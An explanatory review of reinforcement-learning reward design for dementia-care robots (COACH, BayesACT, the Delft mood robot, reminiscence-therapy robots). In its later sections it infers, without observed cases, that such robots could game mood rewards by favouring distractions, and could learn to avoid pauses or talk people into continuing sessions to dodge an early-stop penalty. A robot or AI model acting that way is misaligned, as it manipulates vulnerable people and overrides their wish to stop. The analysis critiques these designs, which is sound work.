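COACH gave 147 prompts when someone had made an error and 152 when nobody had. Most of the false alarms told people to use the soap, and 59 of these came after the wash was complete. These late prompts occurred because the designers had made the system's confidence that a wash was over fade slowly, so that it could recover if it had been wrong. When someone took a long time over the towel, COACH eventually treated their hands as still dirty.

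The 87-year-old woman, who could wash her hands well, would ask "What [did] I do?" after a false alarm and then tell the system to "Shut up". The 81-year-old man tended to obey, which sometimes sent him back to an earlier step and left him so confused that the carer had to come in.

COACH made the opposite mistake, staying silent after a person's error, only 18 times. People then usually failed to finish alone, but they were less frustrated than after a false alarm. A reward function with a large bonus for finishing and small penalties for prompts makes silence the more serious mistake. That makes sense if the aim is clean hands, but the trial suggests that false alarms are worse for the person's mood.

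Hoey and colleagues also calculated the rewards that COACH earned in the trial. It averaged 11.77 per wash with the 73-year-old woman, who needed almost no help, and 1.12 with the 81-year-old man, whose independence improved the most among those with moderate dementia. The reward mostly reflects how easily someone washes their hands, so it's a poor measure of how much the system helped them. To measure that, a researcher has to compare the reward with what would have happened without the system.

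### Weights that no data can supply

Boger and colleagues remark that "while transition models can be constructed from data, rewards cannot". Enough video of people at sinks would show how often they pick up the soap after a prompt, but not how many prompts a finished wash is worth. The researchers set their own reward weights by trial and error, changing them until the simulated behaviour looked right to them.

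Carers find it hard to give a numerical value to a prompt or a half-finished wash, but they can often recognise a good policy. The plan was therefore for carers to criticise what the system did, and the researchers would then look for weights that produced the behaviour the carers preferred. For example, if carers wanted a mild prompt first even when it worked only 30% as often as a specific one, the penalty for the mild prompt would have to be less than 30% of the penalty for the specific one. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from people's choices. Four years later, Hoey and colleagues were still setting the rewards by hand, and listed this among the main problems left to solve.

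### BayesACT: fitting the tone to the person

Every resident in the trial heard prompts in the same recorded voice and manner. In *Affectively Aligned Cognitive Assistance Using Bayesian Affect Control Theory*, Lin, Czarnuch and colleagues suspected that this was a main reason COACH worked for some people and not others. One person may find a prompt too bossy, while another prefers a clear order. The team built a prototype that chooses each prompt's tone as well as its content. It uses BayesACT, a model that Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali introduced in *Affect Control Processes* (2013).

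BayesACT comes from a sociological theory about how people expect to be treated. Surveys ask people how good, how powerful and how active a role or an action seems, on scales that run from −4.3 to 4.3. A nurse scores 1.65, 0.93 and 0.34, so people see nurses as good and fairly powerful. When something happens, it can leave an impression that differs from these settled feelings. The theory measures the mismatch as *deflection*:

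D = Σ (f − τ)²

Here f is a settled feeling and τ is the impression after the event. The sum covers nine numbers, three each for the person who acts, the action, and the person acted on. The deflection is 1.5 if a nurse comforts a patient and over 15 if she ignores the patient. According to the theory, people find deflection unpleasant and act to keep it low.

The prototype estimates who the person at the sink feels they are, and updates this estimate as they move. It then picks the tone that would be normal towards someone with that identity. The model also assumes that a prompt whose tone causes high deflection is likely to confuse someone who knew what they were doing, and that someone who is lost will probably follow a prompt only if the deflection is low.

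In the general model, the reward is the sum of a task reward and a penalty for deflection, so the person's feelings now have their own term. Hoey and colleagues leave the weight of this penalty to further research, so they do not say how much deflection a finished wash is worth. The handwashing prototype does not need the weight because it uses the tone that the theory predicts.

Its measurements are crude. It treats hands held far apart as a sign of power and fast hands as a sign of activity, although slow hands could just as well mean stiff joints. An animated figure gives the prompts, delivering six messages in five styles, such as "bossy", "motherly" and "bored". Twenty-seven people rated videos of these prompts online, and they agreed strongly on how nice each one seemed but much less on how powerful it seemed, the quality that separates an order from a polite request.

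Lin and colleagues ran two tests, both with an actor. In one, she moved briskly and the system started from an identity close to "elder". In the other, she moved slowly and it started from "lonesome elder". The prompts in the first test were livelier and more deferential, as the theory predicts. It remained a hypothesis that people with dementia would follow more prompts if the tone suited them. Hoey hoped the technology might be available within four years, according to Medical Xpress' *Emotionally supportive virtual assistant could help people with Alzheimer's disease* (2017).

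Even if the hypothesis is right, a person can experience low deflection and still be in a bad mood, because low deflection means that events confirm what she already feels about herself. A woman who has come to see herself as weak and lonely will experience little deflection when others treat her that way, so a robot rewarded only for low deflection would get no extra reward for making her feel better.

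## A robot rewarded by the person's emotional response

BayesACT picks a tone that fits how a person already sees herself, whereas a design from Delft University of Technology rewards the robot for improving her mood. *Personalized and Adaptive Cognitive Human-Robot Interaction with a Novel Fuzzy Logic Control* (Munster, 2023) presents the design for people with dementia, and *Personalized Human-Robot Cognitive Interaction via a Novel Fuzzy Logic Control* (Munster and Jamshidnejad, 2025) presents a revised version. The robot keeps a person company through daily routines and learns how to talk to them. Its reward depends only on the person's mood and doesn't include a bonus for finishing a task or a penalty for helping too much.

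### Fitting the robot to a personality

The robot can adjust seven things: how much it talks, how loudly, how much it gestures, how far away it stands, and the style of its suggestions, encouragement and feedback. Its encouragement, for example, can be cooperative ("Together we can make it") or challenging ("I bet you cannot do another round around the block").

The starting values come from fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Someone who scores 60 out of 100 for extroversion, for example, might count as 0.6 "medium" and 0.4 "high". Each rule applies to the degree that its condition is true, and the program blends the results. Munster's rules give people low in extroversion a quieter robot that says less. People low in agreeableness get challenging encouragement, and people high in neuroticism, who tend to be anxious, get gentler feedback.

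Two introverts can still want opposite things when they are sad, so the robot then uses reinforcement learning to adapt to each person. The state is the person's state of mind, on five levels from very bad to very good. Each action raises or lowers one of the seven behaviours by a little or a lot. The robot might learn through Q-learning that one woman wants it to talk less when she is sad, and that her neighbour wants it to talk more.

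### From eight emotions to one reward

After each change in the robot's behaviour, the person rates eight emotions from 0 to 100: excitement, joy, satisfaction, relaxation, boredom, sadness, stress and anger. Fourteen fuzzy rules turn these ratings into a state of mind, and further rules turn that state into a reward.

Suppose a woman is in a bad state of mind and the robot lowers its voice. She then rates joy at 64, satisfaction at 70, stress at 43 and everything else low. The rules below are Munster's, but this example uses invented shapes for the fuzzy sets to keep the arithmetic simple. A score of 70 is fully "high", and the degree of membership falls in a straight line to zero at 40 and at 100.

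1. Her joy is high to degree 0.8, her satisfaction to degree 1 and her stress to degree 0.1.
2. One rule is "if joy is high and satisfaction is high, the state of mind is good". It is only as strong as its weaker half, so its strength is 0.8. Another rule, "if stress is high, the state of mind is bad", has strength 0.1.
3. On a scale from 0 to 100, "good" is a triangle centred on 75 and "bad" is one centred on 25, each 50 wide and 1 high. The program cuts each triangle off at the strength of its rule, which leaves areas of 24 and 4.75. The balance point is (24 × 75 + 4.75 × 25) / 28.75, or about 67, which is closer to "good" than to "neutral" at 50.
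4. A good state of mind earns 1.5. The improvement from bad to good counts as a "positive" change, which adds perhaps 0.5. The reward is 2.0.

Munster's values for the new state of mind are 2.5 for very good, 1.5 for good, 0 for neutral, −1.5 for bad and −2.5 for very bad. The part for the change lies between −1 and +1. If "positive" means +0.5, "very positive" means +1, and the negative labels mirror them, the total rewards include:

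| Mood before | Mood after | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Very bad | Very good | 3.5 |
| Bad | Good | 2.0 |
| Neutral | Good | 2.0 |
| Good | Good | 1.5 |
| Very bad | Neutral | 0.5 |
| Neutral | Neutral | 0 |
| Neutral | Bad | −2.0 |
| Bad | Bad | −2.0 |
| Good | Bad | −2.0 |
| Very good | Very bad | −3.5 |

The robot gains no reward overall by upsetting people and then cheering them up. When a person's mood goes from good to bad and back, the rewards are −2.0 + 2.0 = 0, while two steps of steady good mood earn 3.0.

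Other consequences are less welcome. The robot earns 0.5 for bringing someone from a very bad state of mind to a neutral one, but 1.5 for leaving a good mood as it is. The second reward is larger whatever the exact value of "very positive" or "positive", because the part of the reward for a change in mood can never exceed 1. Calm also earns nothing by itself, because relaxation appears in only one rule, which also requires high joy. A person resting peacefully therefore scores 0, the same as one who is bored. The 2025 version keeps joy, sadness and anger, but replaces the other five emotions, including relaxation, with surprise, fear, disgust, trust and anticipation.

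In that version, each of the two parts of the reward also has its own weight. A designer could use these weights to favour improvement over steady good mood, but the reward would still place no value on the person's independence.

### Twenty volunteers and their simulated doubles

The tests were surveys about imagined situations, without a robot. The 20 volunteers who filled them in were aged 20 to 70, and none had dementia. For the personality rules, they reported their scores on a personality test and said, for example, whether they would prefer a nurse with a loud or soft voice. Munster tuned the fuzzy sets on 12 of the volunteers and tested them on another six. (The 2025 article gives 14 and six.) The typical error was 8% of the range for loudness but 24% for feedback. The most and least anxious of the six wanted about the same kind of feedback, contrary to the rule.

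In another survey, the volunteers said how their state of mind would change if a friend behaved differently from usual. Munster turned their answers into tables of probabilities, which served as simulated people, and generated 100 more simulated people with random variations.

| Simulated people | Best action chosen | Interactions until learning settled |
|---|---|---|
| Six, based on survey answers | 84.3% | About 35,000 |
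| 100, randomly varied, with responses that changed halfway | 81.7% | About 28,000, and 4,000 more after the change |

The percentages are shares of 35 situations, one for each combination of a state of mind and a behaviour. Each situation has four possible changes, so a robot that guessed would pick the best one about a quarter of the time. This robot clearly learned something. But 35,000 interactions would take almost five years at 20 a day, and the person would have to rate eight emotions after each one.

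The personality rules were supposed to shorten the learning time. Munster compared the full system with ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from random behaviour, on the six survey-based simulated people. The rules raised the share of best actions from 81.5% to 85.8% and cut the average learning time for each combination by 12%, from 467 interactions to 411. (The thesis gives 13.3% and the article 13.6%, because Munster divides the difference by the smaller number.) The gain is useful but far too small to make learning from scratch practical with a real person.

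The accuracy figures are also partly circular, because Munster defined the best action with the same fuzzy rules that produce the reward. They show that the robot learned to get a high score from a simulated person, but they do not test whether a high score means that someone feels good. The simulated people also report their emotions perfectly, which is unrealistic for people with dementia.

### Software that reads older faces

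Munster hoped to replace the ratings with software that recognises emotions from faces, though he warned that it might not work in advanced dementia. Recent evidence suggests that old age alone makes such software less reliable. Wang (2026), in *Faces or Models?*, tested five freely available programs on posed photographs of healthy adults. All five did 12 to 15 percentage points worse on people aged 69 to 80 than on people aged 19 to 31. Human raters also did worse on the older faces, but only by about 9 points.

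The kind of error depended on the photographs used in training. Programs trained on the AffectNet collection mistook older people's neutral faces for sad or angry ones 62% of the time. Programs trained on the RAF-DB collection often missed fear, disgust and anger. Both collections came from the internet and included few older people. All the programs recognised happiness almost perfectly at every age.

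These errors would change what the Delft robot learns. Suppose a contented woman sits with her face at rest. If the software correctly classifies her mood as neutral, the robot gets 0 if nothing changes and 2.0 if it makes her smile. If the software mistakes her resting face for a sad one, the robot gets −2.0 if nothing changes and still 2.0 for a smile. The error doubles the gain from a smile, from 2 to 4, which gives the robot more reason to keep bothering her even though she was content. If the software is trained on RAF-DB, the more likely failure is that the robot frightens her and gets no penalty.

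Wang reduced the age gap to about 4 points or less by retraining only the last layer of each program on older faces. The training photographs came from the same studio collection as the test photographs, so the improvement may be smaller in a kitchen. There is also little research to build on. According to Wang, the systematic review *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly* (2025) found only 31 studies from nearly ten years, only six of which examined the effect of age.

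### Faces that show less

Dementia adds problems of its own. Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection*, studied them at the stage where software locates points such as the corners of the mouth. In *AI-Assisted Analysis of Spontaneous Affective Facial Responses for Cognitive Status Assessment* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), people watched cheerful and sad video clips while software analysed their faces. It detected the expected emotion in this many people:

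| Clip | Healthy (20 people) | Dementia (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful, 14 seconds | 13 | 0 |
| Cheerful, 52 seconds | 15 | 4 |
| Sad, 48 seconds | 12 | 1 |

Nearly all the other faces in the dementia group counted as neutral. The healthy group was more than eight years younger on average, which may explain some of the difference. The study also did not establish whether the people with dementia felt less, showed less, or showed it in a way the software missed. In all three cases, a robot that judges its actions by the person's face over the next 14 seconds would earn a reward of 0 for almost everything it does, so it would have little to learn from.

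Apathy, a common symptom of dementia, probably accounts for part of this. Zeghari, König and colleagues (2021), in *Correlations Between Facial Expressivity and Apathy in Elderly People With Neurocognitive Disorders*, filmed 63 older people as they recalled a happy and an unhappy event. Those with more severe apathy, especially blunted emotions, moved some parts of their faces less. Using the voice instead of the face may not solve the problem, because an earlier study by the same team found that apathy also shows in the voice. The relation between facial expression and dementia itself is less clear. *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which people with greater cognitive deficits made more facial expressions after the researchers adjusted for apathy.

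Stiff facial muscles can have a similar effect. In *Facial emotion expressivity in patients with Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease*, Cannavacciuolo, Paparella and colleagues (2023) report that 15 neurologists rated 14 of 24 people with Alzheimer's as having reduced facial expression, compared with 6 of 24 healthy people. The neurologists agreed only slightly on these ratings, so the counts are rough. But they recognised fewer of the emotions that people with Alzheimer's tried to show on request than of those shown by healthy people, which suggests that better software can't recover every emotion from the face.

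The robot learns more slowly when a person's visible reactions are weaker. If they are half as large and the software's errors stay the same size, the robot needs about four times as many observations to tell a good action from a bad one. It may also learn to favour actions that produce a detectable reaction, such as telling a loud joke, over a quiet remark that pleased the person more. Nobody has tested this with the Delft system, but it follows from rewarding the robot for what the camera can detect.

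### Displayed mood, felt mood and wellbeing

Such a reward might be meant to capture displayed mood, felt mood or lasting wellbeing. Displayed mood is what other people or a camera can observe. Felt mood is what the person experiences at that moment. Lasting wellbeing is how well her life goes over months, including her health, abilities and relationships. The Delft reward comes closest to felt mood when the person gives the ratings, and measures displayed mood when a camera replaces those ratings. Neither version measures lasting wellbeing.

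The link between displayed and felt mood in dementia is uncertain. McCreedy, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Emotional Responses in People With Dementia Using Facial Assessment Software*, compared a facial analysis program with a test in which people with dementia choose pictures of faces to show how they feel. In 48 comparisons from 12 people, the two agreed moderately well on happiness, worry and general good mood. This is the best evidence in this report that software can detect some of what people with dementia feel. But the participants seldom reported sadness or anger, the moods a robot most needs to notice, so the study provides little evidence on whether software can detect them.

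*Exploring emotion recognition in patients with mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's dementia* (Kamiya, Osawa and colleagues, 2025) found no such agreement. The researchers filmed 16 people with Alzheimer's and 14 with mild cognitive impairment during rehabilitation classes in Japan. The joy that the software detected did not correlate significantly with how much fun people said they'd had. The study could have missed a moderate link because the groups were small, and people gave their ratings after the class, when some may have forgotten how it felt. The software could also analyse only about half of the footage, partly because people moved or looked down at their work. The paper mentions more encouraging results for pain, from a tool that includes facial analysis and gave consistent results in people with dementia, although consistent results can still be inaccurate. The Delft rules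 have no entry for pain, so a grimace from a sore hip could be mistaken for anger and lower the reward for whatever the robot had just said.

One exercise in these classes shows how much the kinds of mood can differ. People stepped in time to a rhythm while answering questions on a screen. The software detected more fear and surprise in the people with Alzheimer's than in the others, yet those with Alzheimer's rated the exercise 8.4 out of 10 for fun. Kamiya and colleagues think these participants were stressed and afraid of falling, and doubt that the ratings are reliable. But the participants may have been concentrating hard on something they enjoyed. Either way, neither their facial expressions nor their ratings measure whether the class maintained their abilities, which was its purpose.

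### What a robot could learn from smiles

The published Delft robot only changes how it talks. Munster wanted a later version to suggest activities too, and a reward for visible good mood becomes risky once the robot does that. The two examples below are inferred from the reward table and use invented situations. No one has observed a robot behaving this way.

Suppose the robot can suggest either a song or some leg exercises to a woman in a neutral mood. During the song she looks happy for three steps, which earns the robot 2.0 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 5.0. During the exercises she looks strained for two steps and then pleased with herself, which earns it −2.0 − 2.0 + 2.0 = −2.0. The robot learns to suggest the song every time. The exercises might keep her walking for another year, but the state doesn't include her leg strength, so the robot cannot connect her later mobility with its earlier suggestions.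 Planning further ahead would hardly help, because with γ = 0.95 and 20 interactions a day, a benefit one week away counts for less than a thousandth of its value.

When the man loses track of his tea and starts getting upset, the robot can ask "What goes in the cup?" or offer to play music. Suppose the question has a 60% chance of getting him back to making tea, which would please him, and otherwise he stays upset. Asking then has an average reward of 0.6 × 2.0 − 0.4 × 2.0 = 0.4. If music cheers him up 90% of the time, its average reward is 0.9 × 2.0 − 0.1 × 2.0 = 1.6. The robot therefore plays music, and his mood score is high, but he forgets the tea. Distracting him might be kind when he is exhausted, but this robot would do it on any day with the same odds.

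A reward for finished tea would change the second example. If it is worth more than 2 points, asking the question becomes the better choice, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6. The robot would then also need a penalty for assistance, or it might dictate every step. The leg exercises are harder to fix this way. A designer could add points for each session, but would have to decide in advance how much strain a session is worth, which can't be determined from the woman's facial expressions.

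## A robot that talks about memories: good mood, effort and the right to stop

In reminiscence therapy, a person with dementia talks about past events, usually prompted by photographs, music or familiar objects. People with dementia typically remember the distant past better than recent events, so a picture of a childhood home gives them something to talk about. Answering a question can be as strenuous for them as leg exercises, and the therapy is meant to require that effort.

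The benefits of reminiscence therapy seem real but small. Cochrane's *Reminiscence therapy for dementia*, a 2018 review of 22 trials with 1,972 people, found slight improvements in thinking and communication, and in depressed mood when the therapy was one-to-one. Quality of life improved a little in care homes but not overall. The review found no evidence of harm to people with dementia. Digital versions have a weaker record. *Digital reminiscence therapy in dementia care* (Tran, Hu and Kuan, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of tablet apps, virtual reality and similar tools, none of which used a robot. It found no significant effect on mood, thinking, communication or quality of life, and only a possible reduction in symptoms such as agitation.

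### Points for harder questions

A yes-or-no question such as "Is this your house?" gives more help than "What was it like to live there?", which requires the person to search their memory and put an answer together. *Teaching Elaborative Reminiscing to Support Autobiographical Memory and Relationships* recommends yes-or-no questions as stronger support for someone who has trouble remembering. If a robot gets more reward for answers to harder questions, its reward function contains a hidden assistance penalty for asking easy ones.

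*A Simulated Experiment to Explore Robotic Dialogue Strategies for People with Dementia* (Yuan, Sadovnik and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple reward scheme for a robot that talks with people who ask the same thing over and over. After answering, the robot could ask an easy question ("Would you like some tea?"), a moderate one ("What would you like to drink?") or a difficult one ("What do you think about this tea?"). A relevant answer earned the robot 1, 2 or 3 points, depending on the difficulty. An irrelevant answer earned 0.5, and silence lost 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6.

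One simulated person had moderate dementia and a medium interest in talking, and gave relevant answers to 60% of easy questions, 50% of moderate ones and 30% of difficult ones. When the points for irrelevant answers and silences are included, the average reward is about 0.67 for an easy question, 1.03 for a moderate one and 0.70 for a difficult one, so the robot learned to ask moderate questions. When the same person was more interested in talking, the robot learned to ask difficult questions, even though the person stayed silent after 27% of them. When the person was less interested, it asked easy ones.

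When dementia was severe, the average reward for any question was negative. The robot then asked as rarely as it could, but it had to ask at least one time in ten, so it could not learn to leave someone alone. Its reward function also had no term for how the questions made the person feel.

### Eighteen states and seven actions

*Learning-Based Strategy Design for Robot-Assisted Reminiscence Therapy Based on a Developed Model* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot for reminiscence therapy. The robot's state records whether the person's last response was relevant, irrelevant or absent, whether their mood is negative, neutral or positive, and whether they are confused. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 states. As usual, the robot has to infer mood and confusion from behaviour.

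The robot can ask an easy, moderate or hard question about the current picture or song. It can also repeat the question, explain it, or comfort the person. Its seventh action is to let the person choose whether to go on. The robot never corrects a false memory, because reminiscence is not meant to test the person's memory.

After each round, the robot receives the sum of a number for mood, one for confusion and one for the response:

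| What happens in the round | Reward |
|---|---|
| Mood is negative, neutral or positive | −3, +1 or +2 |
| The person is confused, or not confused | −2.5 or +2 |
| No response | −2 |
| Relevant answer to a hard question | +3 or +10 |
| Relevant answer to a moderate question | +2 |
| Relevant answer after any other action | +0.75 |
| Irrelevant answer to a hard question | +1.75 or +3 |
| Irrelevant answer to a moderate question | +0.75 |
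| Irrelevant answer after any other action | +0.3 |

Where the rows for hard questions show two numbers, the researchers trained the robot once with the lower pair and once with the higher pair.

If a woman who is in a good mood and not confused gives a relevant answer to an easy question, the robot earns 0.75 + 2 + 2 = 4.75. If a moderate question upsets her but she still answers sensibly, the robot earns 2 − 3 + 2 = 1. So the robot loses most of its reward when she is unhappy, but the total stays positive as long as she keeps up with the conversation.

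### Three points or ten for a hard answer

Whether a relevant answer to a hard question earns 3 or 10 points greatly affects how much distress the reward can outweigh. If someone gives such an answer while upset and confused, the round earns 3 − 3 − 2.5 = −2.5 with the 3-point reward. With the 10-point reward, it earns 4.5, almost as much as the 4.75 for an easy chat with someone cheerful and clear-headed. If the person is upset but not confused, the round earns 9 with the 10-point reward, nearly twice as much as the easy chat.

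The higher setting also makes failure more acceptable. If we ignore mood and confusion and assume the person either gives a relevant answer or says nothing, a hard question is the better choice at 3 points when it gets an answer at least 80% as often as a moderate one. At 10 points, that threshold falls to a third as often.

The learned policies changed in the direction expected from this arithmetic. With 3 points, the robot followed a relevant answer with an easy question if the person's mood was neutral and a moderate one if it was good. With 10 points, it asked a hard question in either mood. The policies differed in only one other state, when the person was confused, in a neutral mood and had not responded. Under both policies, the robot still comforted someone who was upset and silent.

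The robot spends much of its time in these three of the 18 states. Yuan and colleagues print one full session with the 3-point policy. In 27 of its 51 recorded steps, the simulated person has just given a relevant answer, is not confused, and is in a neutral or good mood. Over the session, the robot asks 35 easy questions, ten moderate ones and no hard ones. Under the 10-point policy, it would have asked a hard question at each of those 27 steps, though harder questions would soon have changed the course of the conversation.

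The higher setting may well be right for some people. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the reward function should depend on whether someone mainly needs mental stimulation or emotional support, and they wanted to adjust it with therapists and people with dementia. Comparing the returns doesn't show which setting is better, because a robot that gets 10 points for an answer will have a higher return than one that gets 3 for the same answer.

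Besides changing the difficulty of its questions, a robot may get more out of a conversation by asking about the person's own life. In *Factors Influencing Conversational Engagement in Robot-Delivered Individual Cognitive Stimulation Therapy*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) put a robot in the homes of eight people with dementia for a week each. It led half-hour sessions of exercises such as recognising landmarks and completing proverbs. They compared open questions about the person's life, such as "What did you use to do for work?", with general ones, such as what curtains and lamps have in common. People talked for 17 seconds in reply to the personal questions and 10 seconds in reply to the general ones, and 29% of the replies sounded positive, against 14%. They did not hesitate or get stuck significantly more often on the personal questions. With only eight people, this is tentative evidence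 that personal questions can bring out more talk and a better mood at once. The 2021 robot is not rewarded for learning this, because it receives the same reward for a personal question as for any other of equal difficulty.

### A choice after two bad moments

If the person is upset or confused twice in a row, the 2021 robot must offer to carry on, change to another picture or song, or stop. Carrying on leaves the simulated person's state unchanged, changing the topic resets it to silent, neutral and unconfused, and stopping ends the session. Otherwise the session ends at 50 rounds or 15 topics.

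Yuan and colleagues used a fixed rule for offering the choice to stop or pick a new picture because they wanted the person to have some control, which should make the conversation less stressful. The reward function is another reason not to let the robot learn when to make the offer. The robot gets 3.75 points a round when someone in a neutral mood gives relevant answers to easy questions. With 20 rounds left and a discount factor of 0.95, those rounds are worth about 48 points, which the robot loses if the person stops. It might therefore learn to make the offer only when it expected the person to pick a new picture.

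The robot makes the offer to stop under a fixed rule rather than by choice, so Q-learning would not connect the outcome with any action the robot chose. Yuan and colleagues therefore assign the outcome to the action just before the offer. Suppose a man is already confused, the robot asks him a hard question, he stays confused, and he then chooses to stop. The lost rounds lower the table entry for asking a confused person a hard question, so the robot becomes less likely to do it again.

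In the printed session, the robot makes the offer once, when the simulated person has been confused twice in a row but is in a good mood and has just given a relevant answer. The person picks a new picture. So the rule can interrupt a conversation that is going quite well. That seems reasonable, because the rule also makes sure that someone who is struggling gets the offer.

The rule does not help someone who is tired but not upset or confused. A woman who has had enough but keeps answering politely never gets the offer to stop. The simulated person can stop only if the robot offers, so the robot never practises with anyone who asks to stop.

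Tiredness is probably common. In sessions recorded by Akinrintoyo and Salomons, people said 21% fewer words per turn in the second 15 minutes than in the first and talked less about themselves, possibly because they were tired or losing interest. The four people who did three sessions or fewer had sounded more positive in their first session than the four who did more, so a good mood did not mean that people wanted more sessions.

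Human interviewers can respond to such signs. The researcher in *Principles and Strategies of Interviewing People with Advanced Dementia* had been a care worker and used that experience to judge when someone was tired, uncomfortable or unable to add more. The interviews were short mainly because of these judgements.

### Two hundred points for stopping early

Zhao and colleagues trained their 2025 robot on the same simulated person. They kept the mood and confusion terms and the 3-point setting, and added large rewards for how the session ends:

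r = response + mood + confusion − 200 × (the person stops early) + 15 × (the session is complete)

The session is complete when the person has covered all the material or reached 50 rounds. The robot also gets a bonus for each new picture or song, but the paper doesn't state its size.

A round in a negative mood earns 5 points less than the same round in a good mood. The 200-point penalty for an early stop therefore equals the loss from 40 such rounds, in a session of at most 50. If the robot simply added up its points, it would accept 39 rounds of negative mood to avoid one early stop.

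Discounting makes the comparison more lopsided. With a discount factor of 0.95, losing 5 points in every future round is equivalent to losing only 5 / 0.05 = 100 points now. Even the worst possible round, with a person who is upset, confused and silent, earns −3 − 2.5 − 2 = −7.5. An endless series of such rounds is worth −7.5 / 0.05 = −150, which is still better than the −200 for stopping, so under this reward function no session can be miserable enough to make it better for the person to stop now.

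The penalty also does not depend on what came before. Suppose a man spends 49 rounds in a neutral mood, gives relevant answers to easy questions, and then stops. The sum of the rewards is 49 × 3.75 − 200, or about −16. If he stays for one more round, it is 50 × 3.75 + 15, or about 203. The 49 rounds of conversation therefore score lower than no conversation at all, because he then stopped.

The penalty has a reasonable defence. In the simulation, the person can stop only after two bad moments in a row, and the robot cannot withhold the offer to stop or argue with the person's decision. It can avoid the 200-point penalty only by preventing bad moments or by helping the person recover from the first before a second occurs. If a hard question raises the chance of an early stop by one percentage point, the robot loses 2 points on average, which nearly cancels the extra 2.25 points it earns for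 a relevant answer to a hard question rather than an easy one. The penalty therefore makes the robot careful with hard questions, as a considerate therapist would be.

But this works only while distress is the sole reason for stopping. A real woman may stop because her daughter has arrived or because she wants lunch. If the robot kept learning from her with the same reward function, it would learn to avoid whatever tends to come before a stop, including harmless things such as a pause that lets her say she has had enough. A robot that composes its own sentences might also learn to talk her into staying. Nobody has observed either behaviour, and Zhao and colleagues did not let the robot learn from real people. Still, a designer could discourage distress by increasing the penalties for bad mood and confusion, without penalising the decision to stop. Keeping the conversation pleasant would still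 benefit the robot's total reward, because it would lose the rewards from later rounds if she stopped. Whether a refusal should ever count against a robot is also an ethical question.

Real sessions are much shorter than the simulated ideal. In *An Edge–Host–Cloud Architecture for ... Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (Zhao, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers later tested a reminiscence robot with 11 people with dementia. The robot used a language model with written instructions, not the learned policy. Sessions lasted 3 to 34 rounds, with an average of 16. At the average pace, 50 rounds would have taken 57 minutes. Two people lost interest after a few rounds, and one of them had been agitated before the session began.

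If those two had been talking to the 2025 robot and had chosen to stop, it would have lost 200 points for each of them. The researchers instead concluded from the trial that robots need to "gracefully back off" or hand over to a carer when someone does not want to engage. The modest effects in trials of reminiscence therapy also suggest that a person loses little by cutting one session short, so the missed therapy is hard to use as a justification for the penalty.

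### Learning which actions help

Besides the new rewards, Zhao and colleagues tested a method for reducing the amount of trial and error. Ordinary Q-learning starts with an empty table and has to discover, for example, that explaining helps a confused person. Their method gives the robot estimates of such effects before it starts to learn:

1. A robot that acts at random talks to the simulated person. The program records the state before each action, the action, the state afterwards and the reward.
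2. Standard algorithms search these records for cause and effect. The result is a diagram in which arrows run from each cause to what it influences, such as from the robot's action to the person's next mood.
3. For each state, another program estimates how much more reward each action brings than an easy question would: effect(a, s) = E[r | a, s] − E[r | easy question, s]. Here E[r | a, s] is the average reward after action a in state s. Because the robot acted at random, the difference reflects what the action did and not the situations in which the robot tended to choose it.
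4. During training, the robot sometimes follows the diagram's suggestion and sometimes its own Q-table. In the most successful version, the share of actions based on the diagram falls from 70% to 20%, while the share based on the table rises from 20% to 70%. The remaining 10% are random.

Most of the estimates agree with common sense. When someone was confused, in a neutral mood and had just given an irrelevant answer, explaining brought 4.3 points more than an easy question. When the person was upset, confused and silent, comforting brought 2.3 points more than an easy question, although explaining brought 4.7 more. Comforting someone who was cheerful and not confused brought over 6 points less than an easy question.

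The robot with this guidance learned faster at first, but plain Q-learning caught up, and the final policies earned similar returns. When the robot kept following the diagram after training, it did worse than plain Q-learning and its sessions became shorter. This is probably because the estimates cover only the reward for the next round, whereas the Q-table also reflects later rewards. The paper's abstract reports higher returns than standard methods, but its learning curves show that advantage only early in training.

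A faster start would be valuable if the robot were learning from a real person, but getting one this way is practical only in simulation. The estimates for repeating, explaining and comforting alone are based on more than 9,000 rounds of random behaviour. At 16 rounds a session, a person would need to sit through nearly 600 sessions with a robot that comforts, explains and asks questions at random.

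The records also came from a simulated person whose reactions the 2021 researchers had based on qualitative studies, without measuring how often each reaction occurs. If explaining helps confused people in the records, it is because the researchers built that effect into the model. Zhao and colleagues asked two dementia nurse practitioners about the diagram. The nurses said it fitted what they knew of dementia care and suggested improvements to the description of the person's state. This gives some support to the general pattern, but two nurses cannot confirm the size of the effects, and the paper reports no similar check of the 200-point penalty.

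### The policy that GPT-5 received

To turn the policy into actual conversation, Zhao and colleagues wrote it into the instructions for GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI. In each round, GPT-5 judges the person's state, looks up the action in a fixed list of 18 numbers, and composes at most two short sentences that carry it out. Decoded, the list gives this policy:

| Person's condition | After no response or an irrelevant one | After a relevant answer |
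|---|---|---|
| Upset, not confused | Comfort | Comfort |
| Upset and confused | Explain | Repeat |
| Neutral, not confused | Easy question | Easy question |
| Neutral, confused | Explain | Explain |
| Good mood, not confused | Easy question | Moderate question |
| Good mood, confused | Explain | Explain |

Under this policy, the robot asks a moderate question in only one state and never asks a hard one, even if the person could manage hard questions and might enjoy them. The 200-point penalty may have contributed to this, since hard questions raise the risk of an early stop. But the 3-point robot of 2021 also tended to choose easy and moderate questions, and it had no such penalty, so the penalty is not needed to explain the pattern.

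The instructions to GPT-5 also never trigger the offer of a choice. During training, a separate rule triggered the offer after two bad moments, so it was never part of the learned policy. The instructions include the offer among the possible actions and give an example sentence for it, but no number in the list leads to it. They also tell GPT-5 to take every action from the list and "Never invent your own action". The example sentence only gives the person two options to choose from and does not mention stopping.

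Suppose a man looking at an old photograph becomes upset and stays upset for five rounds, without being confused. In training, the robot would have had to offer him the chance to stop after the second round. Under the written instructions, it comforts him five times, each time suggesting a lighter topic. If a woman calmly says she would like to stop, the nearest state is an irrelevant answer in a neutral mood without confusion, and the action for that state is to ask an easy question. GPT-5 might still let her stop, but only by departing from its instructions, which language models sometimes do.

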